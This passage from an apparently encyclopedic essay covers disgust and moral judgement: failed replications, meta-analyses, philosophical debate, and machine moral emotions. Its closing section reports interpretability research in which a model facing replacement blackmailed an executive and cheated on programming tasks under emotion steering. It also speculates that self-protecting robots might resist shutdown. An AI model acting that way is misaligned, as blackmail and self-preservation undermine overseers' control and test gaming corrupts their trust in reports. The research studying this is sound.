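d = 0.83 / 1.37 ≈ 0.61

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But with only 40 students, even a difference of this size just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p is about 0.06).

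In the second experiment, 43 students watched the *Trainspotting* scene and then moved to another room, where the experimenter asked roughly half of them to wash their hands. Those who washed judged all six acts more leniently, with a *d* of about 0.85. Schnall and colleagues presumed that washing had reduced the students' disgust, but didn't measure it again afterwards. In the first experiment, the two groups didn't differ in how disgusted they felt. So even if both results were sound, they would be better evidence about the idea of cleanliness than about felt disgust.

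In 2014, David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both experiments using the original materials. They tested 208 people with the jumbled sentences and 126 with the hand-washing, enough for a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the originals. Both differences were practically zero, at about 0.01 standard deviations.

Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that the new data had a ceiling effect. She argued that so many participants had given the acts the most severe ratings that the scale could no longer register a difference, so the results were not evidence about the original findings. She also questioned whether a method that worked in one population should work unchanged in another, since people with different politics draw on different moral concerns. Yarkoni (2014) rejected the statistical objection in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*.

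A ceiling effect is an awkward explanation here because cleanliness is supposed to lower ratings, and people at the top of the scale have plenty of room to move down. Schnall's argument can still work if people would have rated an act beyond the top of the scale, since a slightly softer judgement would then leave their rating unchanged. She reported that in the original data, acts with more extreme ratings showed smaller effects. The averages from her two experiments fit this only partly. In both, students most condemned using a kitten for sexual arousal. That act showed the smallest difference in the hand-washing experiment but the largest in the sentence experiment, although its average there was already 8.25 out of 9 without the cleanliness words.

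### The bitter drink and the repeated memory

Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz reported in 2011 that people who had drunk something bitter judged the acts from the hypnosis study more harshly than people who had drunk something sweet or neutral. The effect was the third largest in Landy and Goodwin's collection, but the study had only 57 participants. The explanation for the gooey substance is hard to apply here, because people who have just swallowed a horrible drink know why they feel bad. Bitterness also produces distaste, not core disgust.

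In 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published a replication of the experiment, using 1,137 people in 11 samples. The overall effects were much smaller than the original one and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one analysis, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not more harshly than after the sweet one, which we wouldn't expect if disgust were responsible. In 2016, Johnson and other colleagues repeated the 2008 memory experiment with a much larger sample. Recalling something disgusting didn't make people judge more harshly, even those who were sensitive to their own bodies.

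This last result is especially damaging because body sensitivity was the best available explanation for why some experiments found an effect and others didn't. Researchers could no longer attribute a failed experiment to participants who didn't notice their bodily sensations.

### The average of fifty experiments

Landy and Goodwin gathered every experiment they could find, published or unpublished, on incidental disgust and moral judgement. The experiments had about 5,100 participants in total. The table gives the average effects as *d*.

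| Experiments included | Effect on judgements of wrong acts (amplification) | Effect on judgements of neutral acts (moralization) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 (50 studies) | 0.21 (13 studies) |
| Published | 0.17 (31 studies) | 0.33 (6 studies) |
| Unpublished | 0.03 (19 studies) | 0.14 (7 studies) |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | Not calculated |

The correction in the last row assumes that the results of small studies, though erratic, should scatter evenly above and below the average. In the published experiments, too many small studies fell on the high side, which suggests that researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate how many studies were missing, added ten hypothetical ones to balance the scatter and recalculated the average.

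No one can know whether those ten studies exist. Small experiments might also find larger effects for a legitimate reason, such as using stronger smells. But the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin did find had an average effect close to zero.

Even an uncorrected effect of 0.11 would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the hand-washing study had about 20. Landy and Goodwin regard 0.11 as an upper limit because some participants were probably annoyed as well as disgusted.

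They also found that smells and tastes had larger effects than pictures and films, while imagining or recalling something disgusting had almost none. Disgust affected judgements about purity no more than judgements about other wrongs. This counts against the theory that disgust has a special connection with purity, at least when the disgust comes from an unrelated source.

*Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions* is the 2008 team's reply. The figures partly support it. The uncorrected average is positive, smells seem to work better than most other methods, and, as the 2008 paper reported, the effect isn't confined to disgusting acts. Landy and Goodwin also couldn't test body sensitivity, because too few studies had measured it, so an average near zero could hide a real effect in some people. *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*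 is Landy and Goodwin's defence. The 2016 and 2020 results have since strengthened their position, because the first came from a direct test of body sensitivity and the second undermined the most impressive of the taste experiments.

### A larger estimate from 2025

*Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), a newer analysis, seems to contradict all this. It combined 101 studies and estimated the amplification effect at 0.40, on a scale almost identical to *d*. But 40 of those studies measured how easily people are disgusted in general, and most of these were correlational. The other 61, which dealt with people's disgust at the time, had an average effect of 0.30.

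That is still nearly three times Landy and Goodwin's figure. One likely reason is that Salvo and colleagues included only peer-reviewed publications, which excluded the kind of unpublished study whose effects had averaged close to zero. Their search ran to October 2021, but their list of studies doesn't include the repeats of the memory and bitter-drink experiments. They also counted a wider range of outcomes, such as religious and political attitudes. Their tests showed little sign of publication bias, but such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

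Some of their more specific results agree with the failed replications. The average effect was 0.00 across 21 studies of washing and cleanliness, and 0.05 across seven studies with dirty or disgusting surroundings. Only direct sensory experiences, such as tastes, smells and pictures, had a sizeable average effect (0.41). A very large, preregistered experiment that used a disgusting smell and checked whether participants were angry with the experimenter would therefore be more useful than another analysis of old studies.

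According to *Emotions and Morality*, a summary from her laboratory, the BMB Lab, Schnall also broadened her account in 2017, arguing that disgust generally protects valuable resources, above all one's own body, and makes people more cautious in economic decisions. If that is right, harsher moral judgements would be only one possible effect of disgust, and perhaps not the main one.

### Why philosophers cared

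These experiments became important in philosophy because they seemed to show that an irrelevant feeling could change people's moral views. May describes two kinds of argument that used them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that we shouldn't trust our moral intuitions without independent confirmation, because emotions can distort them. Joshua Greene argued similarly against intuitions that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Prinz instead used the experiments to support his view that a negative emotion can be enough for a moral judgement.

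May thinks the evidence is too weak for either purpose. Even in the original studies, disgust changed how severely people judged, but it didn't generally change their verdict from "acceptable" to "wrong". He compares it with an experiment in which people judged the behaviour in a story less wrong when the story was easy to read after three in a difficult font. Ratings differed by about one point on a ten-point scale (7.54 against 8.70), which looks much like the effect of disgust, yet nobody takes this as evidence that morality is based on legibility.

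His distinction between severity and verdict is a strong objection to Prinz, who needs disgust to create a moral judgement and not just intensify one. The distinction is less reassuring in practice, because a judge who has already found a burglar guilty still has to choose a sentence. It would matter a great deal if a bad smell in the courtroom made that sentence longer.

May also suggests that moral judgements mostly describe an act but partly express a feeling about it. If so, a disgusted participant might rate a bribe slightly more harshly to express her disgust, without believing that the bribe is worse. None of the experiments can rule this out, because they recorded only the ratings.

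### How much of each claim survives

The claim that moral wrongs elicit disgust has the most support. Salvo and colleagues found that moral wrongs produced more disgust than neutral comparisons, with an average effect of 0.55 across 78 studies. Landy and Goodwin describe evidence that people were more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift after reading about a wrong, which is hard to explain if "disgusting" is only a word for "bad". But it is still unclear whether people feel real disgust at wrongs that involve nothing dirty.

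The evidence for amplification is much weaker than it looked in 2008. A small effect may exist for strong smells or in particular groups of people, but no large replication has clearly shown one. Moralization has even less support. It rests on 13 experiments, most of them small, and participants in the most famous one still thought Dan had done almost nothing wrong. Inbar and Pizarro had already judged moralization the least supported of the three claims.

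These results are little help in deciding whether moral emotions are innate. All the participants were adults or nearly so, and they already had both a capacity for disgust and a set of moral rules. A large effect would have shown that they used nausea as evidence of wrongness, but they could have been born with that habit or learned it from parents who called bad behaviour disgusting. Haidt and Prinz disagree about nativism, yet both ran experiments of this kind and welcomed the early results. The failed replications weaken both men's case that emotion drives judgement. They weaken the position of Haidt's side slightly more, because Graham and colleagues had also used the smell experiments to argue against reducing all morality to harm.

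The findings are also compatible with most of the social intuitionist model. Anna could judge Julie and Mark instantly, and invent her reasons afterwards, without relying on any bodily feeling. The findings weaken support for the more specific idea that people routinely mistake an unrelated bodily feeling for a moral intuition.

Disgust at the act itself might still matter even if disgust from a smell does not. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people read about characters who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' judgements depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. This is evidence against the idea that the stronger feeling simply decides the judgement, but the dilemma is unusual and gives people a strong reason to set their disgust aside. Prinz can also point out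 that briefly smelling fart spray does not give anyone a lasting moral sentiment.

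## Machines designed to have moral emotions

Nativists hold that evolution gave people some of their moral emotions. A machine's builder can try to create such emotions deliberately, by deciding what triggers each one and what it does. The best-known attempt gave a military robot a form of guilt.

### A robot with a guilt variable

The roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented the system in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that they chose guilt from Haidt's list of moral emotions because it can lead to constructive changes in behaviour. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes how the system works.

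Before the robot fires, a separate component called the ethical governor checks the action against rules based on the laws of war. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The adaptor deals with harm that the governor fails to prevent.

The robot's guilt variable rises when its operators criticise what it has done. It also rises when the robot compares the damage it can observe after an attack with the damage it predicted, and finds that the real figure is higher by more than a set margin. The adaptor then adds

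guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β is the seriousness of the incident, and θ is a threshold operators set for each robot before the mission. The scaling factor a is 1 for a mission of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Arkin and colleagues adapted the rule from a psychological model in which the same expression gives the log odds that a person will feel guilty.

The adaptor finds β by multiplying each kind of harm by a weight and adding the results. In the published example, a robot helicopter predicts no harm to civilians and bombs an enemy unit. The bombing kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building.

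| Harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution to β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 step | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 step | 25 |

The total is 77. The mission is of medium importance and the example leaves out θ, so the adaptor adds 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

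Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. With its guilt at 57.75, the robot can no longer use its bombs, so it attacks the next target with missiles and again harms more civilians than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. Arkin and colleagues give no figure for this second increase. If one civilian died and the robot again underestimated both kinds of harm by one step, the rule would add 0.75 × 76 = 57, for a total of 114.75.

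The robot can still do reconnaissance, but it can't use a weapon again until people have reviewed the mission or overridden the restriction. According to Communications of the ACM, two people would have to approve before the robot could fire after refusing to. The guilt variable never falls during a mission. Arkin and colleagues stress that the numbers are arbitrary, and they tested the system only in simulation.

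Like human guilt, the variable responds to particular acts and changes what the robot does next. But the two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the robot's failure to predict the damage. If it had correctly predicted two deaths and the target had been important enough to justify them, its guilt would have risen by 1.5 points at most. By contrast, a soldier who knowingly killed two civilians might feel terrible even if his orders allowed it.

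People who feel guilty also tend to confess, apologise and make amends, none of which the robot can do. It wouldn't blame another robot for the same attack either, so it lacks half of what Prinz calls a moral sentiment. Arkin and colleagues don't claim that the robot feels anything.

IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* calls Arkin's work daring and creative, and suggests that a real artificial conscience would need emotions such as guilt and grief. But the adaptor's guilt rises only after the harm. The governor acts earlier by applying rules, without any guilt. People often refrain from an act because they expect to feel guilty about it, and the adaptor has no equivalent.

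### Four Confucian sentiments

A broader proposal for social robots draws on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who thought people are born with four "sprouts" of morality: commiseration, shame and disgust, respect and deference, and a sense of right and wrong. Designers would give a robot working substitutes for all four, defined by how they affect its decisions. These would replace empathy, which designers choose more often.

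Empathy can be a poor guide to what is right. Researchers have built an empathic chess robot that encourages a losing player, suggests good moves and sometimes plays badly on purpose. This is kind to a losing child, but the robot responds only to how the child feels. If a man furious with his neighbour asks his robot to help slash the neighbour's tyres, sharing his anger won't give the robot a reason to refuse, but a sense of right and wrong might.

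Mencius's term for shame and disgust covers more than the adaptor's guilt. The twelfth-century commentator Zhu Xi explained it as shame at one's own bad conduct and dislike of other people's, which is very close to Prinz's combination of self-blame and other-blame. "Disgust" here means something like disdain and doesn't imply nausea or contamination.

The proposal is a starting point for a design. It leaves the hardest choices to the builder, who must decide what the robot should be ashamed of and what it should do when two sentiments conflict. If the man with the grudge is eighty, for example, deference might favour obeying him.

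### Guilt and fairness as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that earn a higher score, called the reward. A builder can subtract points when the program harms others. Unlike the adaptor, a program trained this way can learn to avoid a harmful action before taking it.

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of simple neural networks on a gambling game. The two agents took turns choosing for both of them between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. The lottery paid out separately to each agent. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner got the worse outcome, the chooser lost points in proportion to how far the partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average.

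Suppose the safe option gives 10 points and the lottery gives either 20 or 4, for an average of 12. An agent with no guilt penalty should choose the lottery. If the agent has a guilt weight of 1.118, it loses 1.118 × 8 ≈ 8.94 points whenever its partner gets 4, which is 8 below the average. This happens half the time, so guilt lowers the lottery's average value by 4.47 points to 7.53, and the agent should choose the safe option.

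The weight of 1.118 came from an earlier experiment in which 40 people played a similar game and rated their happiness. When a partner got a bad result, people's happiness fell more if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had made it, and Mehta and Shah estimated the size of this difference.

| Player | Guilt weight | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without guilt | 0 | 10.1% |
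| Agents with a weak penalty | 0.5 | 15.0% |
| Agents with a penalty equal to the shortfall | 1 | 39.8% |
| Agents with the weight estimated from people | 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People | – | 48.4% |

The experiment shows that a guilt penalty can make agents more cautious on a partner's behalf, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents have a human amount of guilt. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the true value could easily be zero or negative. The estimate also measured points of happiness per bad result, but the agents' rule used it to multiply lost winnings. Mehta and Shah call the weight "neurally grounded", but they calculated it from people's choices and ratings without using the brain scans. They trained each kind of agent only once, so chance may explain the gap between 39.8% and 45.9%. People may also have played safe partly because they dislike risk, whereas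 only guilt gave the agents a reason to be careful.

Fairness terms work in a similar way. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike both having less than others and having more. An agent built on this idea gets

reward = own payoff − α × (how far others are ahead, on average) − β × (how far others are behind, on average)

The α term, a dislike of being behind, works rather like resentment, and the β term, a dislike of being ahead, works rather like guilt. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) explains that agents with the β term do their share of unpaid work, while agents with the α term have a reason to punish those who take too much.

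Most such agents must be given the other agents' rewards, information people never have about one another. Mohamed and colleagues instead had each agent learn to predict its own reward and then estimate what it would have earned in another agent's place. In one game, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Fairness-minded agents that used these estimates harvested more than agents given the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In another game, agents had to leave enough apples for more to grow. There, agents given the true rewards harvested more, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

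This is a crude version of the perspective-taking that Prinz counts as one of the ingredients of morality. It works best when everyone wants the same things, because an agent that loves apples would misjudge the position of one that doesn't.

The strength of a fairness term also matters. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), agents playing the ultimatum game settled on equal splits once the term was strong enough. A weak term made responders accept worse offers, because they put more weight on reaching a deal.

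The Fehr–Schmidt formula leaves out anger on a stranger's behalf, which is central to moral anger on Haidt's definition. The formula compares each of the other agents only with the agent itself. An agent with ten apples therefore loses the same amount of reward whether the other two agents have five each or one has nine and the other has one. If one of them robs the other, the agent's reward doesn't change.

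### Machines with bodies to protect

People's disgust probably evolved to protect a body that infection can kill. A penalty, by contrast, lowers a program's score without damaging the program. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines a similarly vulnerable body.

Living bodies have to keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits. Man and Damasio suggested building robots that have to regulate themselves in the same way, using soft materials full of sensors. Engineers usually try to make robots tough, but these would be deliberately vulnerable, so events would be good or bad for the robot itself, depending on whether they brought it closer to breaking down. They thought this could give the robot an equivalent of feeling, and they wanted to add empathy so that it wouldn't look after itself at other people's expense.

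Later work has tested parts of the idea in software. In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described an image-recognition network whose ability to learn went up or down depending on what it recognised. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which image. In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Man simulated agents that each had to keep an internal state within limits. The agents learned to help a partner only when the partner's distress directly worsened their own condition, not when they could merely observe the partner's state.

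That result is encouraging for anyone who wants helpful machines, but the motive is selfish. An agent that helps because its partner's hunger hurts it would do just as well to cut the link that makes it feel that hunger.

A soft robot might come closer to having core disgust. If a corrosive liquid had once damaged its skin, it could learn to avoid the liquid and any cloth that had touched it, much as someone who was sick after eating mussels avoids them. Unlike the guilt-penalised agents, it would then be avoiding contaminants to protect its own body. It would still have no reason to condemn the person who spilled the liquid. And a robot that protects its own body may have a reason to resist being sent into danger or switched off.

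### Real feelings or a convincing display

In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues that robot builders face a dilemma. He imagines a robot helping an elderly woman out of bed. If she winces and it doesn't react, she may conclude that it doesn't care. Such apparent indifference could hurt people who deal with these machines every day, which is a reason to build robots that respond emotionally.

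A robot that only displays emotion may get the display wrong and upset the person it interacts with. If it gets the display right, the person may become attached to a robot that feels no attachment in return, and the robot or the company behind it could take advantage of that. Scheutz notes that people form such one-sided bonds even with Roomba vacuum cleaners. A robot with real emotions could return the attachment, but it may also be able to suffer.

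Scheutz thinks builders should give machines real emotions as the lesser evil. He would accept some risk of machines suffering to prevent what could become large-scale exploitation of people. He adds that emotions could help a robot decide quickly when it has no time to calculate. He also says a sufficiently complex machine might develop states like guilt even if no one planned them.

Giving robots real emotions, as Scheutz proposes, might not stop them from manipulating their owners. People with real feelings exploit those who love them, and a robot that could be lonely would have a motive to do the same. A less drastic option is to build robots that recognise emotions without having them, which Scheutz himself says is possible. The robot could notice the wince, stop lifting and ask where it hurts, without feeling sorry or pretending to. Scheutz doubts that designers can stop people from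 reading feelings into machines, and they probably can't stop it completely. But a robot that looks like a hoist and talks plainly should mislead fewer people than one with sad eyes.

### Moral machines or safe ones

The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins object to building artificial moral agents at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), they argue that supporters have to justify building such machines, and that nobody should develop them commercially until supporters have done so.

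A common justification for building moral machines is that robots will inevitably work in hospitals and on battlefields, where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such places without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to a human operator, who makes the decision.

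Another justification for moral machines is that they would do less harm. But lawnmowers and lifts can also hurt people, and engineers deal with that by adding guards and sensors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that builders who aim to prevent injury should call their machines safe. Calling a robot moral encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

The ethical adaptor illustrates their worry. If Arkin and Ulam had called their variable "excess damage" instead of "guilt", the robot would have behaved the same way, but people would have been less likely to think it felt sorry.

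Formosa and Ryan's reply, *Making Moral Machines*, distinguishes machines that designers have made safe from machines that represent moral considerations and apply them. A cash machine that always pays out the right amount acts as an honest person would, but it has no representation of honesty and can't adjust to a situation its designers didn't foresee, as a machine of the second kind might. Formosa and Ryan think it is more useful to judge each machine by what it is for and where it will work than to approve or reject all moral machines at once. They also reject the objection that people disagree too much about ethics for anyone to program it, since nearly everyone agrees on some things, such as that it is wrong to kill for fun.

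Their distinction is a reasonable defence of machines that weigh moral considerations, but a weaker defence of machines with moral emotions. A care robot might have to decide whether to alert an old man's family when he hasn't moved for hours, although he has asked for privacy. It would need a way to weigh his privacy against his safety, and perhaps a rule for when to ask a person, but it is less obvious that it would also need to feel guilty or seem to.

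### The case against machine disgust

Even someone who wants machines to have guilt or compassion should hesitate to give them disgust. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that societies have repeatedly projected disgust onto groups they wanted to exclude, including Jews, gay people and low-caste Indians. Anger at least involves the thought that someone has done harm, and that person can deny it or apologise. People who find someone contaminating want to keep him away, and nothing he says is likely to change that. Similarly, Haidt and Rozin's participants still disliked Hitler's sweater after it had been washed.

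Guilt and disgust would therefore go wrong in different ways in a machine. A robot with too much guilt might be useless, like the helicopter with no weapons. A robot with misplaced disgust might avoid a patient because he was homeless or had a disfigured face. If ten thousand robots ran the same software, they would all avoid him.

The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's repugnance at human cloning could express a wisdom they were unable to put into words. If so, a machine without disgust might miss something important. But people were also once disgusted by interracial marriage, and the feeling alone can't show which reaction was wise. Finding out requires looking for reasons, and a machine could consider those reasons without feeling disgust.

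Some of disgust's practical uses are worth copying in machines. A hospital robot should treat a glove that has touched an infected wound as contaminated, along with anything the glove touches next. But its builder can program it to treat the glove as clean once someone disinfects it, and to react only to things that carry disease. Such a robot need not avoid a clean sweater because a murderer wore it, or condemn anybody.

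A care robot may even do its job better without feeling disgust. Human nurses have to overcome disgust when they change soiled sheets or dress an infected wound, and patients notice when they don't quite manage it. A robot that showed disgust would add to a patient's embarrassment. It would still need to know what disgusts people, to understand why a patient won't eat soup with a hair in it. But if it learned this from what people say and write, it would also learn which groups of people they have found disgusting.

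## What language models have learned about disgust and blame

Language models learn about disgust from what people have written. Any patterns of condemnation they may have come from their training. Their developers don't give them a guilt variable like the one in Arkin's robot, or a list of things to find revolting.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Suppose a story says that a man had been stealing from his grandmother for years, and the next sentence begins "When his sister found out, she was". The next word is more likely to be "furious" than "delighted". To predict many such sentences well, a model has to learn what makes people angry and what angry people do.

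In post-training, developers train the model to write as one character, a helpful assistant, by favouring some answers over others. They might favour answers that decline to help with a fraud, but they can't anticipate every situation. According to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's summary of its own research, the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining, much as a method actor gets inside a character's head. The model could therefore have learned condemnation in pretraining, from the furious sister in the story, or in post-training, from the developers' preference for refusals.

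### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They began with 171 emotion words, including "disgusted", "contemptuous", "indignant", "angry", "guilty" and "ashamed". For each word, Claude wrote twelve stories on each of 100 topics without using the word itself, which made 205,200 stories in all. In one story about guilt, a man who has secretly pawned his grandmother's engagement ring keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

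The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activations in stories about that emotion − average activations across all the emotions

Suppose the model had only two activations instead of a very long list. If they averaged (5, 1) in stories about anger and (3, 2) across all the stories, the anger vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Researchers measure how strongly a new passage activates the vector by multiplying each of the passage's activations by the matching number in the vector and adding the results. A passage with activations (6, 0) would score 12, and one with (3, 2) would score 4. Sofroniew and colleagues also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues from the vectors, since these are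 unrelated to emotion.

The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words. The "angry" vector was active when a user wrote that a colleague had taken credit for the user's project and been promoted for it. The "guilty" vector was active when a user had gone to a party and forgotten his mother's birthday. The words that the "guilty" vector makes most likely, besides "guilt" and "guilty", are "conscience", "shame" and "blamed", so the model's representation of guilt is closely linked to blame.

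The vectors' arrangement resembles the way people rate emotions. The vectors differ most along a dimension running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant (26% of the variation), and next most along one running roughly from calm to intense (15%). For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Anger, hostility and frustration formed one group, and sadness and grief another. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results mirror earlier work in which a model's representations of anger and disgust overlapped. Anger and disgust are also hard to tell apart in people's reports about moral wrongs.

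### Replications

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. He used the version with pretraining but no post-training, and 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The emotions again formed sensible families, and the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72. The correlation for intensity was 0.67, but only when he used all 171 emotions and looked at the later stages of the model's processing, so he doesn't count that result as replicated.

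Because this model had no training as an assistant, its arrangement of emotions must come from pretraining. Hollowell found much of the arrangement in the fixed numbers that stand for each word before the model uses any context, where the correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48. So part of the arrangement is knowledge of which words have similar meanings. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also report that models organise emotions by pleasantness and intensity, the latter in three smaller models. This organisation doesn't show that the emotions affect a model's behaviour, and Hollowell didn't test whether they do.

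### Turning emotions up and down

To test that, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its activations, or subtracting one, while it worked. In one experiment, they asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model processed an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 15% of the time.

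In another experiment, the model played an email assistant called Alex. It learned from company emails that another system was about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Adding a modest amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. The "desperate" vector also made the model much more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

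Weak steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. The model wrote, "Let him BURN." The message condemned Kyle's affair, but it is a poor example of moral anger by Haidt's definition, because Alex had an obvious stake in the outcome.

In a better example, a user asked how to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with chance-based rewards. The "angry" vector became active as the model wrote that the request would exploit vulnerable people, and less active once it had refused. The potential victims were strangers, and the response protected them. But the researchers found this example by searching the transcripts that activated the vector most, so it doesn't show that refusals usually involve this vector. They also didn't report testing whether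 the model would have helped if the vector had been weakened.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* offers an explanation that relies less on emotion for why steering can change how often a model refuses. Words typical of refusals lie in the unpleasant, low-intensity part of the map, so pushing a model's activations towards that part makes those words, and therefore a refusal, more likely. This explanation is harder to apply to the programming tasks, where the "desperate" vector changed the model's solution while its wording stayed composed. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) usefully extends steering to several models that outsiders can inspect, but its vector measures only how positive or negative a passage is, so it can't separate anger from guilt.

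None of the main case studies in Claude is about disgust or guilt. Nervousness is the closest thing to a conscience in them. When researchers weakened the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer reservations about it. But the nervousness may just be fear of getting caught rather than moral concern.

The same "guilty" vector can represent the guilt of the user, a character in a novel or the assistant, depending on whose words the model is processing or writing. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the person speaking and the other person in a conversation, but none specific to the assistant. To find out whether a model has anything like Prinz's moral sentiment, the researchers could check whether the "angry" vector becomes active when another agent commits blackmail, and the "guilty" vector when the model has just done so itself. They could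 then weaken the "guilty" vector and see whether the model becomes less likely to admit what it did.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these functional emotions because the states affect the model's behaviour somewhat as the corresponding emotions affect people's. They say this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also point out that a language model has no emotional circuitry inherited from evolution and has learned its emotion concepts from human culture and language.

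### Feeling joy, feeling remorse

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed the text that a model judged rather than the model's activations. They took 4,678 situations from a collection based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. All involved conduct that people disagree about, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to add an emotion to each situation, so that one version began "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy..." and another "Feeling remorse...". They used six positive emotions and six negative ones, including disgust and anger.

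Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. Saim and Jiang used a second dataset of reasonable and unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. An emotion reversed the order if the unreasonable claims in a group then had a higher average rating than the reasonable ones. If adding a negative emotion lowered the average for reasonable claims from 5.5 to 4.0 and raised the average for unreasonable claims from 3.0 to 4.5, the gap would go from +2.5 to −0.5.

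The table shows the average change in acceptability for the contested situations, and how often emotions reversed the order in the second dataset.

| Who rated | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion | Order reversed (positive / negative emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
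| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Emotions affected the smallest models most and hardly affected GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't shift systematically as models do, but four people rating 100 situations aren't enough to establish that. One of them accounts for most of the rise with negative emotions (+0.85), while the other three averaged +0.04. With positive emotions, the four people moved slightly further in the expected direction than GPT-5.1 did.

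The prompt also gave the models reason to treat the emotion as relevant. It showed them all three versions of a situation together and told them to consider how much the added emotions changed its acceptability.

This differs from Schnall's experiments with smells and dirty desks, where the person judging felt disgusted for reasons that had nothing to do with the act. Here the person acting has the emotion, and what someone feels while doing something is often good evidence about why she is doing it. A father who is sad when he cuts off his teenage daughter's internet has probably tried other things first, whereas one who is angry may be retaliating, so judging the two differently isn't necessarily a bias.

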